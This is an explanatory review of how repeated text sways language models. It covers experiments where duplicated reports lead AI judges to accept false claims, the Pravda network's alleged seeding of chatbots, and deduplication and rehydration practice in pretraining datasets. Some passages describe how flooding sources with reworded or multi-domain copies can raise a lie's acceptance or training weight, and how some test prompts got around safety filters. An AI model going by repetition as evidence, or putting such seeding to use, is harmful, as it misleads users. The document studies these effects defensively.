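A chatbot that searches the web adds the pages it finds to its prompt, so it may read several copies of one story before answering. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how repetition affects a model's choice between conflicting sources. They gave 13 open-weight models conflicting tables about fictional people, places and organizations. For example, a government registry might give one date of birth and a social media user another. The models generally preferred the government's version.

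When the researchers included the social media user's table twice, all 13 models came to prefer that user's version, even though no new source had confirmed it. Repeating the table changed the measured preference by an average of 30 points on a 100-point scale. Naming a second user above a single table, which added a source, changed it by only 6 points. The models therefore responded much more to the repeated text than to the number of sources behind it.

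Telling models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Schuster and colleagues had more success when they further trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to give the same answers with and without a repeated table. This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%. They tested the method only on artificial tables, so it may work less well on news articles.

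Metales and colleagues studied reports of a single claim, with no opposing source. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people and attributed the reports to invented news outlets. Four models acted as judges, meaning that each read the reports and answered whether the claim was true. In some prompts, a note explained that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. This table shows the share of false claims that each judge accepted:

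| Judge | 1 report | 3 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies | 3 copies with note | 10 copies with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 55% | 44% | 74% | 51% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 78% | 50% | 82% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 86% | 85% | 0% | 0% |

Without a report, no judge accepted more than 1% of the claims. They accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, as expected, since they had no other information about these people. Llama 3.2 and phi4 became far more confident after reading two more copies of a report they already had. That increase is the problem, since accepting such a claim isn't necessarily a mistake.

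The effect remained when the judges had a third option, "Unsure". With one report, phi4 chose "Unsure" for 68% of the false claims and accepted 33%. With three copies of the report, it accepted 96%.

More copies didn't always increase acceptance. Llama 3.2 and phi4 both accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. Prompt length doesn't explain phi4's drop, because phi4 still accepted 93% of claims when the prompt mixed three copies with seven unrelated reports. Part of its drop came from long answers that reached the length limit before a verdict, and excluding them raises its ten-copy acceptance rate from 50% to 61%. Llama 3.2 accepted fewer claims with the mixed prompt than with three copies alone, so prompt length may explain its drop.

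The judges also differed in how much the outlets mattered. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. But Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a single source was enough to change every model's preference, including that of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The tasks may explain the difference, since their models had to choose between two conflicting answers, while a judge could reject the claim.

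Rewording copies sometimes made them more persuasive. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim when the three reports used different words, compared with 76% when they were identical. An article reworded by a chatbot could therefore persuade such a model more than a plain reprint would, and text-matching detectors usually miss reworded copies.

The note about shared origin had no significant effect on Llama 3.2 or phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim that came with the note, true or false. It seems to have treated the note as a warning rather than simply counting the three reprints as one source, since it had accepted 64% of the false claims when given a single report without a note. A note falsely describing the reports as independent didn't significantly increase any judge's acceptance.

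Copies of a report were less persuasive when the claim contradicted a well-known fact. Phi4 accepted 7% of these claims with no report and 24% with three copies. But copies also raised its acceptance of correct updates to old facts from 5% to 20%, so a model that ignored repeated reports completely might miss some real news.

The judges in these experiments read the copies while answering, and their weights did not change. A judge's reaction to three copies in a prompt is therefore weak evidence of what it would believe after training on three copies.

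### One report per duplicate cluster

A note didn't help some judges, so Metales and colleagues tried removing the copies. They used the stream of reports described earlier, but this time a judge decided which claims the smaller model should learn. As reports arrived, the judge saw either all of them or only the earliest from each duplicate cluster.

| Judge | False claims accepted, all reports | False claims accepted, one per cluster | True claims accepted, all reports | True claims accepted, one per cluster |
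|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56% | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| phi4 | 57% | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% | 85% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% | 69% | 67% |

Every judge accepted fewer copied lies, and none lost more than 4.2 percentage points of true claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved the least because it had usually accepted the first report. The smaller model also learned fewer lies. With phi4 as the judge, it learned 51% of the lies about invented people, down from 83%.

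Simple counting rules worked poorly in place of a judge. Accepting any claim with three reports let in every copied lie but only a quarter of the true claims. Requiring reports from two clusters still let in 57% of the lies, because the simulated detector missed 8% of copies and each missed copy looked like a new source. With ten copies, the chance of missing at least one is

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57

Someone who wants to spread a lie can therefore get it past this rule more often by publishing more copies. The rule also rejected half of the true claims because they had only one source.

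The researchers repeated the experiment with 15,084 real news articles, into which they inserted the claims. They combined an ordinary near-duplicate detector with the entity-novelty test, which finds many reworded copies by looking for the same names and figures. They used only phi4 and Llama 3.2 as judges. The results for phi4 were:

| How the false claim spread | Accepted with all reports | Accepted with one report per cluster |
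|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reprints | 57% | 9% |
| Articles reworded by a language model | 67% | 14% |
| Reworded articles with invented details | 67% | 34% |
| Two outlets that coordinated without copying each other | 62% | 61% |

The first result is too optimistic because the researchers had used the same text detector to find those reprints. The reworded articles are a fairer test. But the judge read only the outlet's name and the sentence with the claim, so the experiment doesn't show how it would respond to full articles.

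Removing copies lowered the share of true claims that the judge models accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2. Llama 3.2 had relied on repetition to accept true claims as well as false ones, so without the copies it rejected some accurate news.

The defense failed against coordinated outlets because there were no duplicates to remove. If two outlets agree to tell the same lie and write separate articles about it, a duplicate detector correctly classifies the articles as different texts. It doesn't detect the coordination, which is why the outlets' agreement isn't evidence for the claim. Information about ownership or past coordination might help, but the researchers didn't test it.

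### Does Pravda seed chatbots or fill gaps?

The Pravda network publishes huge numbers of copied pro-Kremlin articles, and some researchers suspect it does so to influence chatbots, a tactic often called "LLM grooming". In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten major chatbots had repeated the network's arguments a third of the time, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*. NewsGuard argued that the network was flooding search results and web crawlers with falsehoods, which distorted how models handle news.

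*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review) reported much lower rates. The researchers tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

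The two sets of results aren't directly comparable because NewsGuard tested more chatbots and used its own prompts. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard didn't publish all of those prompts, wrote some to get around safety filters, and counted answers that identified a claim as disinformation. If the last objection is correct, the one-third figure overstates how often the chatbots endorsed the network's claims.

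Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the Pravda citations to data voids, which are topics with little reliable coverage. If nobody else has written about an obscure allegation, a chatbot that searches for it may find only Pravda pages. Their results support this explanation. Of the 34 citations, 14 came from five specific prompts adapted from NewsGuard, and 20 came from five other prompts that closely followed Pravda stories. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none.

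But missing coverage and deliberate seeding can occur together. A propaganda network is most likely to influence answers on topics that no other sources cover, and it could look for such topics or invent them. Alyukov and colleagues expected successful seeding to produce Pravda citations across all kinds of prompts. A campaign that worked only on obscure topics would not meet that expectation, but it could still mislead people who ask about those topics. The study also tested only 13 prompts, all on one day.

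Neither result shows that training on Pravda articles changed a model's beliefs. The chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues tested could search the web, so they may have found the cited pages while answering, and relatively few of the network's pages have turned up in Common Crawl. The studies also didn't vary the number of copies. A more direct experiment would give a chatbot one Pravda article about an obscure claim, then ten copies, and then the ten copies plus one reliable report that contradicts them. If the extra copies made little difference but the reliable report changed the answer, a lack of reliable coverage would be the better explanation.

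## Does removing duplicates make models better?

Removing some duplicates from web data usually improves a model's benchmark scores, but removing nearly all of them can give worse results than removing only some. Pages with several copies tend to be better than pages with none, so some developers now delete the duplicates and then repeat certain pages. No one has tested whether copying is also a sign of quality in news, where the number of copies also depends on contracts and ownership.

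### Why the early answer was yes

A duplicate uses up training time without teaching the model much. Lee and colleagues showed that models copied far less text after deduplication. In 2022, Hernandez and colleagues found that repeating even a small fraction of the training data made models worse at predicting new text, according to *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026). The damage didn't grow steadily with the amount of repetition. Training on more text may not fully repair the damage, according to *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026). One weakness of the 2022 experiment is that models of every size trained on the same number of tokens, which was too few for the large models and too many for the small ones.

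*DataComp-LM* compared several deduplication methods on the same web text. Each resulting dataset trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on about 28 billion tokens. The CORE score averages 22 tasks, with 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers:

| Duplicates removed with | Tokens removed | CORE score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 24.7 |
| Exact matching | 13% | 26.0 |
| MinHash | 18% | 25.6 |
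| Exact matching and MinHash | 24% | 25.0 |
| Bloom filter | 26% | 26.8 |
| Suffix array | 33% | 26.6 |
| Exact matching, MinHash and suffix array | 41% | 26.8 |

Every deduplication method improved scores, by up to 2.1 points. The differences between methods are less reliable. Combining exact matching with MinHash gave a lower score than using either alone, which suggests that chance can shift a score by about a point.

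In earlier tests for RefinedWeb, Penedo and colleagues also got better scores from removing repeated passages than from using MinHash alone. Combining the two methods brought no further improvement.

Some redundancy escapes all of these methods. In tests for CuraWeb, Li and colleagues compared exact deduplication with a method based on meaning, and concluded that templated pages substantially reduced performance. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that this problem grows as models become more capable, because two texts with the same meaning then change the model's weights in nearly the same way. A chatbot's rewrite of a wire story could therefore act as a duplicate when training a large model, even if it acts as new text when training a small one.

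### What happened when FineWeb's builders removed more

When Penedo and colleagues began work on FineWeb, they assumed that more deduplication would give better models. They ran MinHash across all 96 snapshots, from newest to oldest, and removed every page that matched one in a newer snapshot. The oldest snapshots lost as much as 90% of their text, and the dataset shrank from 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion.

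They then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens and tested them on eight benchmarks of common sense and general knowledge. The models did little better than those trained on data that hadn't been deduplicated, and much worse than those trained on RefinedWeb. When they instead deduplicated each snapshot separately, 20 trillion tokens remained and the scores matched RefinedWeb's.

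To find out why, they examined a snapshot from late 2013, which Common Crawl calls 2013-48. Global deduplication had kept 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. The researchers deduplicated the removed pages against one another, which left 171 billion tokens. They then trained one model on the kept pages and another on these removed pages, using 28 billion tokens for each, according to Hugging Face's online account of the project. The model trained on the kept pages scored lower. Those pages contained more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted text.

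Global deduplication lowered the share of good pages in the dataset, although a newer snapshot still held a copy of each. A good article often stays online for years, so the crawler collects many copies that deduplication then removes, while a spam page may disappear or change before the crawler's next visit.

Suppose each of ten snapshots contains the same 80 good pages, plus 20 junk pages that appear in no other snapshot. Junk makes up 20% of the 1,000 pages. Global deduplication leaves 80 good pages and 200 junk pages, so the share of junk rises to 71%. The oldest snapshot keeps only its junk. Deduplicating each snapshot separately removes nothing, so the share stays at 20%.

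Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters with hundreds of thousands of pages. Removing clusters of fewer than about 100 pages, roughly the number of snapshots, may do harm. Most clusters of news stories are far smaller than that, so if the hypothesis is right, removing reprints would do little for benchmark scores.

The researchers also tried milder forms of global deduplication on the 20 trillion tokens. Keeping one page per URL removed 71.5% of them, and three methods that deleted repeated lines removed 78% to 85%. All four gave worse models than deduplicating each snapshot separately. Hugging Face points out that better filters might change this, because they could remove the junk that global deduplication leaves behind.

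These experiments barely test how much harm repetition itself causes. A sample of 350 billion tokens is less than 2% of the full 20 trillion. If a story has 40 copies in the full dataset, the chance that more than one is in the sample is only about 15%. The models therefore differed mainly in which pages they were trained on, and much less in how often each page was repeated. A developer who trained on all 20 trillion tokens would train on all 40 copies.

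### Two explanations from DataComp-LM

DCLM-Baseline, the dataset built for *DataComp-LM*, still contained many near-duplicates because its builders had deduplicated it in 100 separate parts. The duplicates did not visibly harm models. *DataComp-LM* suggests this may be because only large amounts of duplication are harmful, or because thorough deduplication removes many high-quality documents.

Its own experiments are inconclusive. With one Bloom filter setting, processing the data as a whole gave a CORE score of 41.7, compared with 40.6 for processing it in 32 separate parts. With another setting, using 10 parts gave 39.7 and using 32 gave 40.0.

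Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, tested both explanations. They reduced DCLM-Baseline from 3.8 trillion tokens to 138 billion in four ways and trained a model with 7 billion parameters on each result. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25:

| How the researchers chose the text | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop each duplicate cluster as a whole | 34.1 | 25.1 |
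| Deduplicate globally, then sample | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Sample pages at random | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Keep one copy of each page with seven or more duplicates | 45.8 | 40.0 |

The first method kept many repeats and gave by far the worst model, so heavy duplication does seem harmful. The other results support the second explanation. Random sampling produces few repeats in such a small sample, but it favors pages with many copies. A page with 40 copies has a 77% chance of appearing in the sample at least once, compared with 4% for a page with one copy. Scores fell with global deduplication, which removes this advantage.

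The last row is the strongest evidence that copied pages are better training data. The rule in that row discarded more than 96% of the documents in DCLM-Baseline, yet the model trained on the remaining documents did about as well as the one trained on a random sample.

The difference is probably smaller than the MMLU scores suggest. Models of about 12 billion parameters scored 58.3 on MMLU and 55.0 on CORE when trained on DCLM-Baseline, and 56.8 and 53.3 when trained on another team's deduplicated version. Deduplication mattered more when Fang and colleagues trained on the same data repeatedly. After ten passes, the deduplicated version was slightly ahead on CORE, by 49.5 to 49.0, but still behind on MMLU. Developers who run short of good text and make many passes over it may therefore benefit more from deduplication than those who make one.

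### Repeating pages on purpose

If copied pages are better than other pages but too many copies are harmful, a developer can use rehydration, which means keeping one page from each cluster of duplicates, recording the cluster's size, and using that size to decide how often to repeat the page.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, deduplicated each language across all snapshots and then set the number of repeats from their quality filters. For each cluster size, they calculated the share of pages that the filters removed. The size with the lowest removal rate got a weight of 10, so the model sees those pages ten times. Sizes with a removal rate above the average for the language got a weight of 1. The researchers interpolated between these two points for the remaining sizes. If the interpolation is linear, the weight for clusters of k pages is

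w(k) = 1 + 9 × (R − r(k)) / (R − r_min)

where r(k) is the removal rate for that cluster size, R is the rate for the whole language and r_min is the lowest rate for any size. Suppose the filters remove 40% of all pages, 20% of those in the best group and 30% of those with three copies. A page with three copies then gets a weight of 5.5.

In French, the filters removed the largest shares of pages that had no copies and of pages that had the most, and smaller shares of the pages in between. Most of the other languages that the researchers checked showed a similar pattern, though the best cluster size varied with the amount of text. Separate training runs on pages from different cluster sizes gave closely matching results, so the pattern doesn't depend only on how the filters measure quality.

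The researchers tested each step with models of about 1.5 billion parameters in nine languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. Deduplication generally raised scores, but the gain varied widely between languages and was close to zero in some. The size of the gain didn't depend on how much text a language had. Rehydration generally gave a further clear improvement, even where deduplication had helped little.

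These results are consistent with the earlier ones for English. FineWeb-2 compared global deduplication with no deduplication. FineWeb also found a small gain in that comparison, and global deduplication did worse only than deduplicating each snapshot separately.

The developers of K2-V2, a model with 70 billion parameters, used fixed weights. They deduplicated their web data globally and then repeated pages according to how many copies they had found:

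| Copies found | Times repeated in training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2–5 | 3 |
| 6–100 | 5 |
| 101–1,000 | 8 |
| More than 1,000 | 10 |

*K2-V2* describes the weights as heuristic choices based partly on small experiments, and calls duplication "only an indirect indicator of quality". *FineWeb-2* criticizes this scheme for favoring the most-copied pages, which it found to be generally worse. This matters little for K2-V2 in practice, because text with more than 1,000 copies makes up less than 0.01% of its training mixture. The middle groups matter much more, since pages with more than one copy make up about 65% of the English web text in the mixture.

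For Salesforce's xGen-small models, Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (*xGen-small Technical Report*, 2025) kept several versions from each duplicate cluster, so that repeated documents don't always have the same wording. For a wire story, the model might train on the agency's text once and on two clients' edited versions once each. This would probably reduce memorization somewhat, since a lightly edited copy adds less to memorization than an exact one.

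In *Olmo 3*, the developers made the two decisions separately. They first deduplicated the text and then repeated documents according to their quality. Fang and colleagues' results suggest that a direct measure of quality adds useful information to the duplicate count. They ranked pages by both the number of duplicates and a quality classifier's score, then kept one copy of each of the best pages. CORE rose to 46.1 and MMLU to 46.0, both higher than when they chose pages with seven or more duplicates.

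### What the weights do to news

The earlier example compared a news agency with 10 widely reprinted stories and a local newspaper with 50 unreprinted ones. The agency's share of the text was 89% with every copy kept and 17% with one copy of each story. Under K2-V2's weights, each agency story counts five times, so the 10 stories count as 50 and each publisher has half of the text.

The weights depend on where the boundaries between groups happen to be. A story with one reprint has two copies and gets a weight of 3, so the model trains on it more often than if the developers had kept both pages. A story with six copies gets the same weight as one with 100. Most clusters in the CC-News sample were pairs, so the jump in weight from 1 to 3 probably affects more news stories than any other jump.

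Repeat visits by the crawler also change the weights, even if nobody reprints anything new. Suppose the crawler collects every page in the example in three snapshots. Each local story now has three copies and a weight of 3, and each agency story has 123 copies and a weight of 8. The agency's stories count as 80 in total and the local paper's as 150, which lowers the agency's share to 35%.

Nijkamp and colleagues recorded these two kinds of copying separately. They counted how many snapshots a document appears in, which shows how long it stayed online, and how many domains it appears on, which shows how widely it spread. A developer with both counts could give more weight to lasting articles without doing the same for wire stories reprinted on many sites.

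### Is a widely copied news story a better one?

Rehydration by cluster size assumes that people copy good text more than bad text. Alrashed and Orabona explain the reasoning behind a related method, which keeps only pages found in at least two existing datasets. Each dataset's builders used their own filters, so each decision to keep a page is some evidence of its quality. If the filters make different mistakes, a page that passed several of them is less likely to be junk.

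The method worked for Arabic, where a model trained on the matched pages scored 0.161, compared with 0.154 for one trained on ArabicWeb24, the best single dataset. But most of ArabicWeb24's text had no match in the other datasets, and it was still very good. Alrashed and Orabona conclude that agreement between datasets is a sufficient sign of quality but not a necessary one. Similarly, a local paper's exclusive report could be excellent even though nobody else printed it.

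For news, the votes are often not independent. In the CC-News sample, 40 of the 123 genuine matches were between outlets with the same owner. If a chain's central office makes one decision to put an article on 150 sites, K2-V2's weights would repeat the article eight times. Agency copy is somewhat better evidence because client editors can usually choose which stories to run, but only from the agencies their company pays for, and some sites may publish a whole feed automatically.

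Contracts can change how many copies a story has even when the quality of the reporting stays the same. Suppose 150 sites carry an AP story and 60 of them belong to one chain. If the chain ends its AP contract, the next story of the same quality appears on 90 sites and gets a weight of 5 instead of 8.

Copy counts are also easy to manipulate. Someone who publishes an article on six domains instead of one raises its weight from 1 to 5, if the pages pass the developer's filters. The Pravda network already reposts material on dozens of sites. Deduplication alone would remove most of the benefit of posting identical copies, but rehydration would restore part of it.

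The number of times a news story is copied is probably some evidence of its quality. Editors have reason to pick accurate and important stories, and a widely printed agency report is likely to be better written than an average web page. Keeping the duplicates may therefore raise benchmark scores, since the text that would replace them in a web crawl is often an advertisement or a list of keywords. But a widely printed news story isn't necessarily better than one with fewer copies.

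The published experiments can't separate the quality of pages that other sites copy from the quality of pages that stay online. Fang and colleagues counted duplicates of all kinds, many of which were probably repeat crawls of the same page, so their results could reflect how long pages stayed online. *K2-V2* recommends using the number of years a document persists as a quality signal. To test copying in news, a researcher could train one model on articles that were reprinted and another on articles that weren't, drawing both sets from the same outlets and years and matching them for time online.

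### What benchmark scores leave out

Even that experiment would show only which articles raise benchmark scores. These studies mostly test whether models can answer exam questions, complete everyday sentences or understand short passages. A model could get the same score whether the agency in the example supplied 17% of the news or 89%. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated FineWeb only on academic benchmarks, and the FineWeb-2 paper notes that its tasks don't measure bias or diversity. Fang and colleagues warn that repeating selected documents can strengthen biases.

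Nijkamp and colleagues argue that incomplete deduplication gives more weight to frequently copied documents, which can make a new dataset look better than its competitors on benchmarks even though its builders never openly chose that weighting. They would rather record the number of copies and let developers decide how to use it during sampling.

These scores don't measure memorization either. A model trained on many repeated articles could do well on MMLU and still recite them. The planned repeats in K2-V2 are probably too few to have this effect on their own. Five repeats in 12 trillion training tokens is about one per 2.5 trillion, and in the Hubble experiments memorization was barely detectable at the higher rate of one copy per 500 billion. But K2-V2 is almost nine times the size of the largest Hubble model, and any edited reprints that its detector missed would add to the count.

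## Does cleaning remove the duplication or hide it?

Cleaning does both. It removes most exact copies and shrinks the largest duplicate clusters, but many edited copies of news stories stay in datasets that their builders call deduplicated. It also usually deletes the evidence of where the removed copies were, so someone who uses the dataset later can't tell whether a story ran on one site or on 40.

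### What "deduplicated" can mean

The audit of state media in FineWeb shows how much the word can leave out. A table in the paper by Li and colleagues compares news datasets and lists their own, with 118 million articles, as deduplicated. Those articles come from only 58 million URLs. The other 60 million are further copies of pages from the same addresses, and nearly all of them are in English:

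| Part of the dataset | How the builders deduplicated it | Pages | Different URLs | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, from FineWeb | Each snapshot separately | 79 million | 21 million | 73% |
| Other languages, from FineWeb-2 | Each language across all snapshots | 39 million | 37 million | 5% |

Li and colleagues say they kept the repeats to show what models train on, and they recommend the smaller version for search systems.

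These repeats come from the crawler revisiting the same pages, not from other outlets reprinting the articles. Li and colleagues checked 3,000 articles whose URLs appeared more than once. In 59% of cases the extracted text was identical, and in the rest only headers, footers or layout differed. An exact comparison across snapshots would therefore have removed more than half of the repeats.

Neither total measures copying between outlets. A news agency's article carried on a state broadcaster's site has its own URL there and counts as a separate article, so the 58 million may still include many reprints.

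### What a second pass finds

*DataComp-LM* tested several finished datasets by running MinHash over each one as a whole. The last column shows how many of the remaining pages this would have removed:

| Dataset | Pages | Earlier deduplication | Further pages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.2 billion | Bloom filter, in 100 parts | 85% |
| RefinedWeb, as rebuilt for *DataComp-LM* | 2.0 billion | MinHash and suffix array, in 16 parts | 45% |
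| Dolma v1, without empty pages | 4.6 billion | Bloom filter for exact copies, all at once | 36% |
| RefinedWeb, official version | 968 million | MinHash and suffix array, apparently all at once | 0% |

The two versions of RefinedWeb are the most useful to compare, because both were deduplicated with the same kinds of detector. Dividing the data into 16 parts seems to have left nearly half of the pages as duplicates. The test can't separate the two causes of DCLM-Baseline's 85%, which are the division into 100 parts and the use of a Bloom filter that defines duplicates differently from MinHash. Dolma's builders processed everything at once but looked only for exact copies. These figures cover web pages of all kinds, so the rates for news could be quite different.

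The official RefinedWeb may still contain copies despite its 0% result. A second MinHash pass looks for the same kind of similarity as the first, so it finds little new. *DataComp-LM* used 14 bands of nine numbers. At those settings, if a newspaper cuts the last 30% of an agency story, its version has a 44% chance of matching the original. If the newspaper also adds 100 words of local reporting, the chance falls to 7% for the 404-word story used as an example earlier. Both kinds of copy could be common in a dataset that passes the test. Shilov and colleagues likewise found many slightly altered copies of passages in an already deduplicated training dataset.

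Leftover copies are easier to notice when people search a dataset than when they train on it. *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024) describes a searchable collection built partly from RedPajama. Searches returned many duplicates, especially web pages, because RedPajama's builders had compared documents only within separate parts of the dataset. The researchers could remove duplicates from each set of search results, which took far less computing than cleaning the whole collection. Training has no such step, so the model trains on whatever copies remain in the data.

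A Portuguese project shows how much a second pass can matter for a news-heavy collection. In *Fine PT-PT Web*, Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026) processed 71 collections from Arquivo.pt, the Portuguese web archive. Deduplicating each collection separately cut 731 million pages to 148 million. They then removed low-quality pages and compared the collections with one another, which left 24.6 million. They attribute much of this second cut to overlap between collections, but they don't report how many pages the quality filter removed.

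### Why builders divide the data

Builders split a dataset into shards, parts that a program processes separately, because a detector that compares everything at once needs a great deal of storage or memory. *LSHBloom* estimates that a standard MinHash index for 100 billion documents would need 555 terabytes of disk space. Its own method, which replaces the index with Bloom filters, would need 32 terabytes. PUFFER, the disk-based index described earlier, would need about 13 terabytes at the 128 bytes per document that Yang and colleagues reported.

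Smaller datasets need much less memory and processor time. *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* reports that checking 1.4 trillion tokens with a Bloom filter takes 1.5 terabytes of memory and 933 processor hours, or about ten hours on a machine with 96 cores. MinHash would need more of both.

Another method compares shards in pairs, without loading the whole dataset at once. *The Nordic Pile* (2023), which describes a dataset of Nordic languages, divided each language into shards of at most 40 gigabytes, ran the detector on every pair of shards, and merged the resulting clusters. This gives roughly the same result as one global pass but requires many runs. With 32 shards there are 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs, and each shard goes through the detector 31 times.

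Besides reducing cost, using shards lets developers keep a larger dataset, often without lowering benchmark scores. *DataComp-LM* describes the number of shards as a trade-off between ease of processing and the amount of text left at the end. With one Bloom filter setting, it projected that 32 shards would leave 3.9 trillion tokens and a single pass only 1.3 trillion.

Published duplicate rates are hard to compare because they depend on the size of the pool. When *DataComp-LM* ran the same filter on pools of different sizes, the filter removed 29% of a pool of 114 billion tokens and 46% of one with 569 billion. Each page was more likely to have a copy in the larger pool.

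### Forty copies in 32 shards

Suppose 40 newspapers print slightly different versions of a story, and a builder assigns their pages to shards at random. If the detector recognizes all the versions, it keeps one in every shard that has any. A given shard receives none of k copies with probability (1 − 1/S)ᵏ, where S is the number of shards. The expected number of survivors is therefore

S × [1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵏ]

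For 40 copies and 32 shards, this gives 32 × [1 − (31/32)⁴⁰], or about 23. The same formula gives these results for other clusters:

| Copies before deduplication | Left with 16 shards | Left with 32 shards | Left with 100 shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 8.7 | 9.6 |
| 40 | 14.8 | 23.0 | 33.1 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 32 | 100 |

Deduplicating within shards removes most copies of a cookie notice that appears 1,000 times, but hardly any ordinary news reprints. Most clusters in the CC-News sample were pairs, and with 32 shards both copies in a pair survive 97% of the time. A builder can remove a large share of all pages and still keep nearly all copies of most reprinted stories.

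The Allen Institute for AI split Olmo 3's data into 32 shards, but it first removed exact copies across the whole dataset. Matching within each snapshot removed 24% of the pages, and matching across snapshots removed another 43%. The 40 edited versions of the wire story would all pass this stage because they aren't exact copies.

The institute then divided the remaining 12.7 billion pages into 32 shards and ran MinHash on each shard separately, which removed about a quarter of the pages. It reports that the shards were roughly equal in size but not how it assigned pages to them, which affects how many duplicates remain. If it assigned pages at random or by website, the 40 newspapers' versions would be spread widely across the shards and about 23 would remain. If it grouped pages by crawl date, versions fetched in the same week would mostly land in the same shard, and perhaps only a few would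 remain.

The final stage again split the data into shards and searched each one separately for repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, or roughly 80 words. The institute gives the number of shards as 57 in one place and 56 in another. If it assigned pages to 56 shards at random, the 23 remaining versions would fall into about 19 of them. The program keeps at least one occurrence of each repeated passage in a shard, so about 19 copies of the story's shared text would survive. The other four pages would keep mainly what their own editors had added.

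Together, the three stages cut the number of pages by 75%, from 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion. Under these assumptions, almost half of the wire story's copies would remain. The estimate also favors the pipeline, since any version with a similarity below the threshold of 0.8 would survive MinHash regardless of its shard.

### Which copy survives

When a detector does work, it creates a different problem, because the builder keeps only one page from each cluster and that page's website then appears in the dataset as the source of the text.

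Suppose a newspaper publishes an investigation, one partner reprints it under license, and three scraper sites copy it. FineWeb keeps one of the five copies at random, so there is a 60% chance that it keeps a scraper's copy and a 20% chance that it keeps the newspaper's own page. If the newspaper blocks the crawler, its page cannot be chosen.

FineWeb's leftover repeats partly make up for this. Its builders chose which page to keep separately in each snapshot, so if all five pages appear in ten snapshots, the newspaper's page has an 89% chance of being kept at least once. On average, though, six of the ten surviving pages would still be from scrapers. Applying the same rule once across all snapshots would leave only one page, and the newspaper's chance would fall back to 20%. Removing more copies can therefore remove more evidence of where the text came from.

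Olmo 3 keeps the most recently crawled version, but this rule doesn't favor the original either, since the crawler may have visited a scraper site last. The rule also applies only to near-copies. From each group of pages with identical text, the pipeline had already kept one arbitrarily.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection's pipeline ranks matching pages by source priority, document quality and fixed tie-breaking rules, then removes the lower-ranked page of each pair. This could protect original reporting if the priorities placed news agencies and known publishers above scrapers. But the report doesn't list the priorities, and "source" may refer to whole collections, such as Common Crawl or a data supplier, rather than to individual publishers.

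For computer code, when identical files appear in several repositories, Reflection prefers the one whose repository has more stars and forks, which are signs that other programmers use it. A news pipeline could similarly prefer the copy from the site named in an article's credit line. That would help when a client keeps the "(AP)" at the top of a story, though many editors remove it.

Beam's developers also kept a record that links every stretch of training text to the document it came from, which most pipelines don't do. The record lets them check exactly what the model trained on, but it can't restore information that deduplication discarded. If the surviving page is a scraper's, the record leads only to the scraper.

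### Removing a publisher by domain

Losing track of copies matters most when a publisher wants its work out of a dataset. Developers usually handle this by domain, which is easy to automate but misses copies on other sites. The result depends on when they do it. Take the newspaper investigation with five copies again, and assume that the detector finds all of them across the whole dataset and keeps one at random:

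| How the developer removes the newspaper's pages | Chance that a copy of the investigation stays |
|---|---|
| By domain, before deduplication | 100% |
| By domain, after deduplication | 80% |
| By duplicate cluster | 0% |

If a developer blocks a newspaper's domain before deduplication, as pipelines with a list of banned addresses typically do, any copy of an article that remains comes from another site. Blocking the domain after deduplication removes the article only if the copy kept was the newspaper's own page. To remove the text itself, the developer needs to know which pages were grouped as duplicates.

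Removing whole clusters can go too far, though, because it also deletes the licensed partner's copy, to which the partner may have its own rights. The problem is worse with agency stories. If a local newspaper asks for its pages to be removed and one of them is an AP report, deleting the cluster also removes AP's own version and every other client's. Removing only the newspaper's domain can accidentally have the same effect if deduplication kept only the newspaper's copy.

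Publishers have mostly fought over pages on their own sites. The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that Common Crawl still held articles that publishers had asked it to remove. Common Crawl replied that its crawler collects publicly accessible pages and doesn't log in to websites or go behind paywalls. Publishers sent the organization a cease-and-desist letter in June 2026. Deleting every page from a publisher's domain would still leave copies that other sites had syndicated or scraped in the archive. It also wouldn't change datasets already built from older snapshots.

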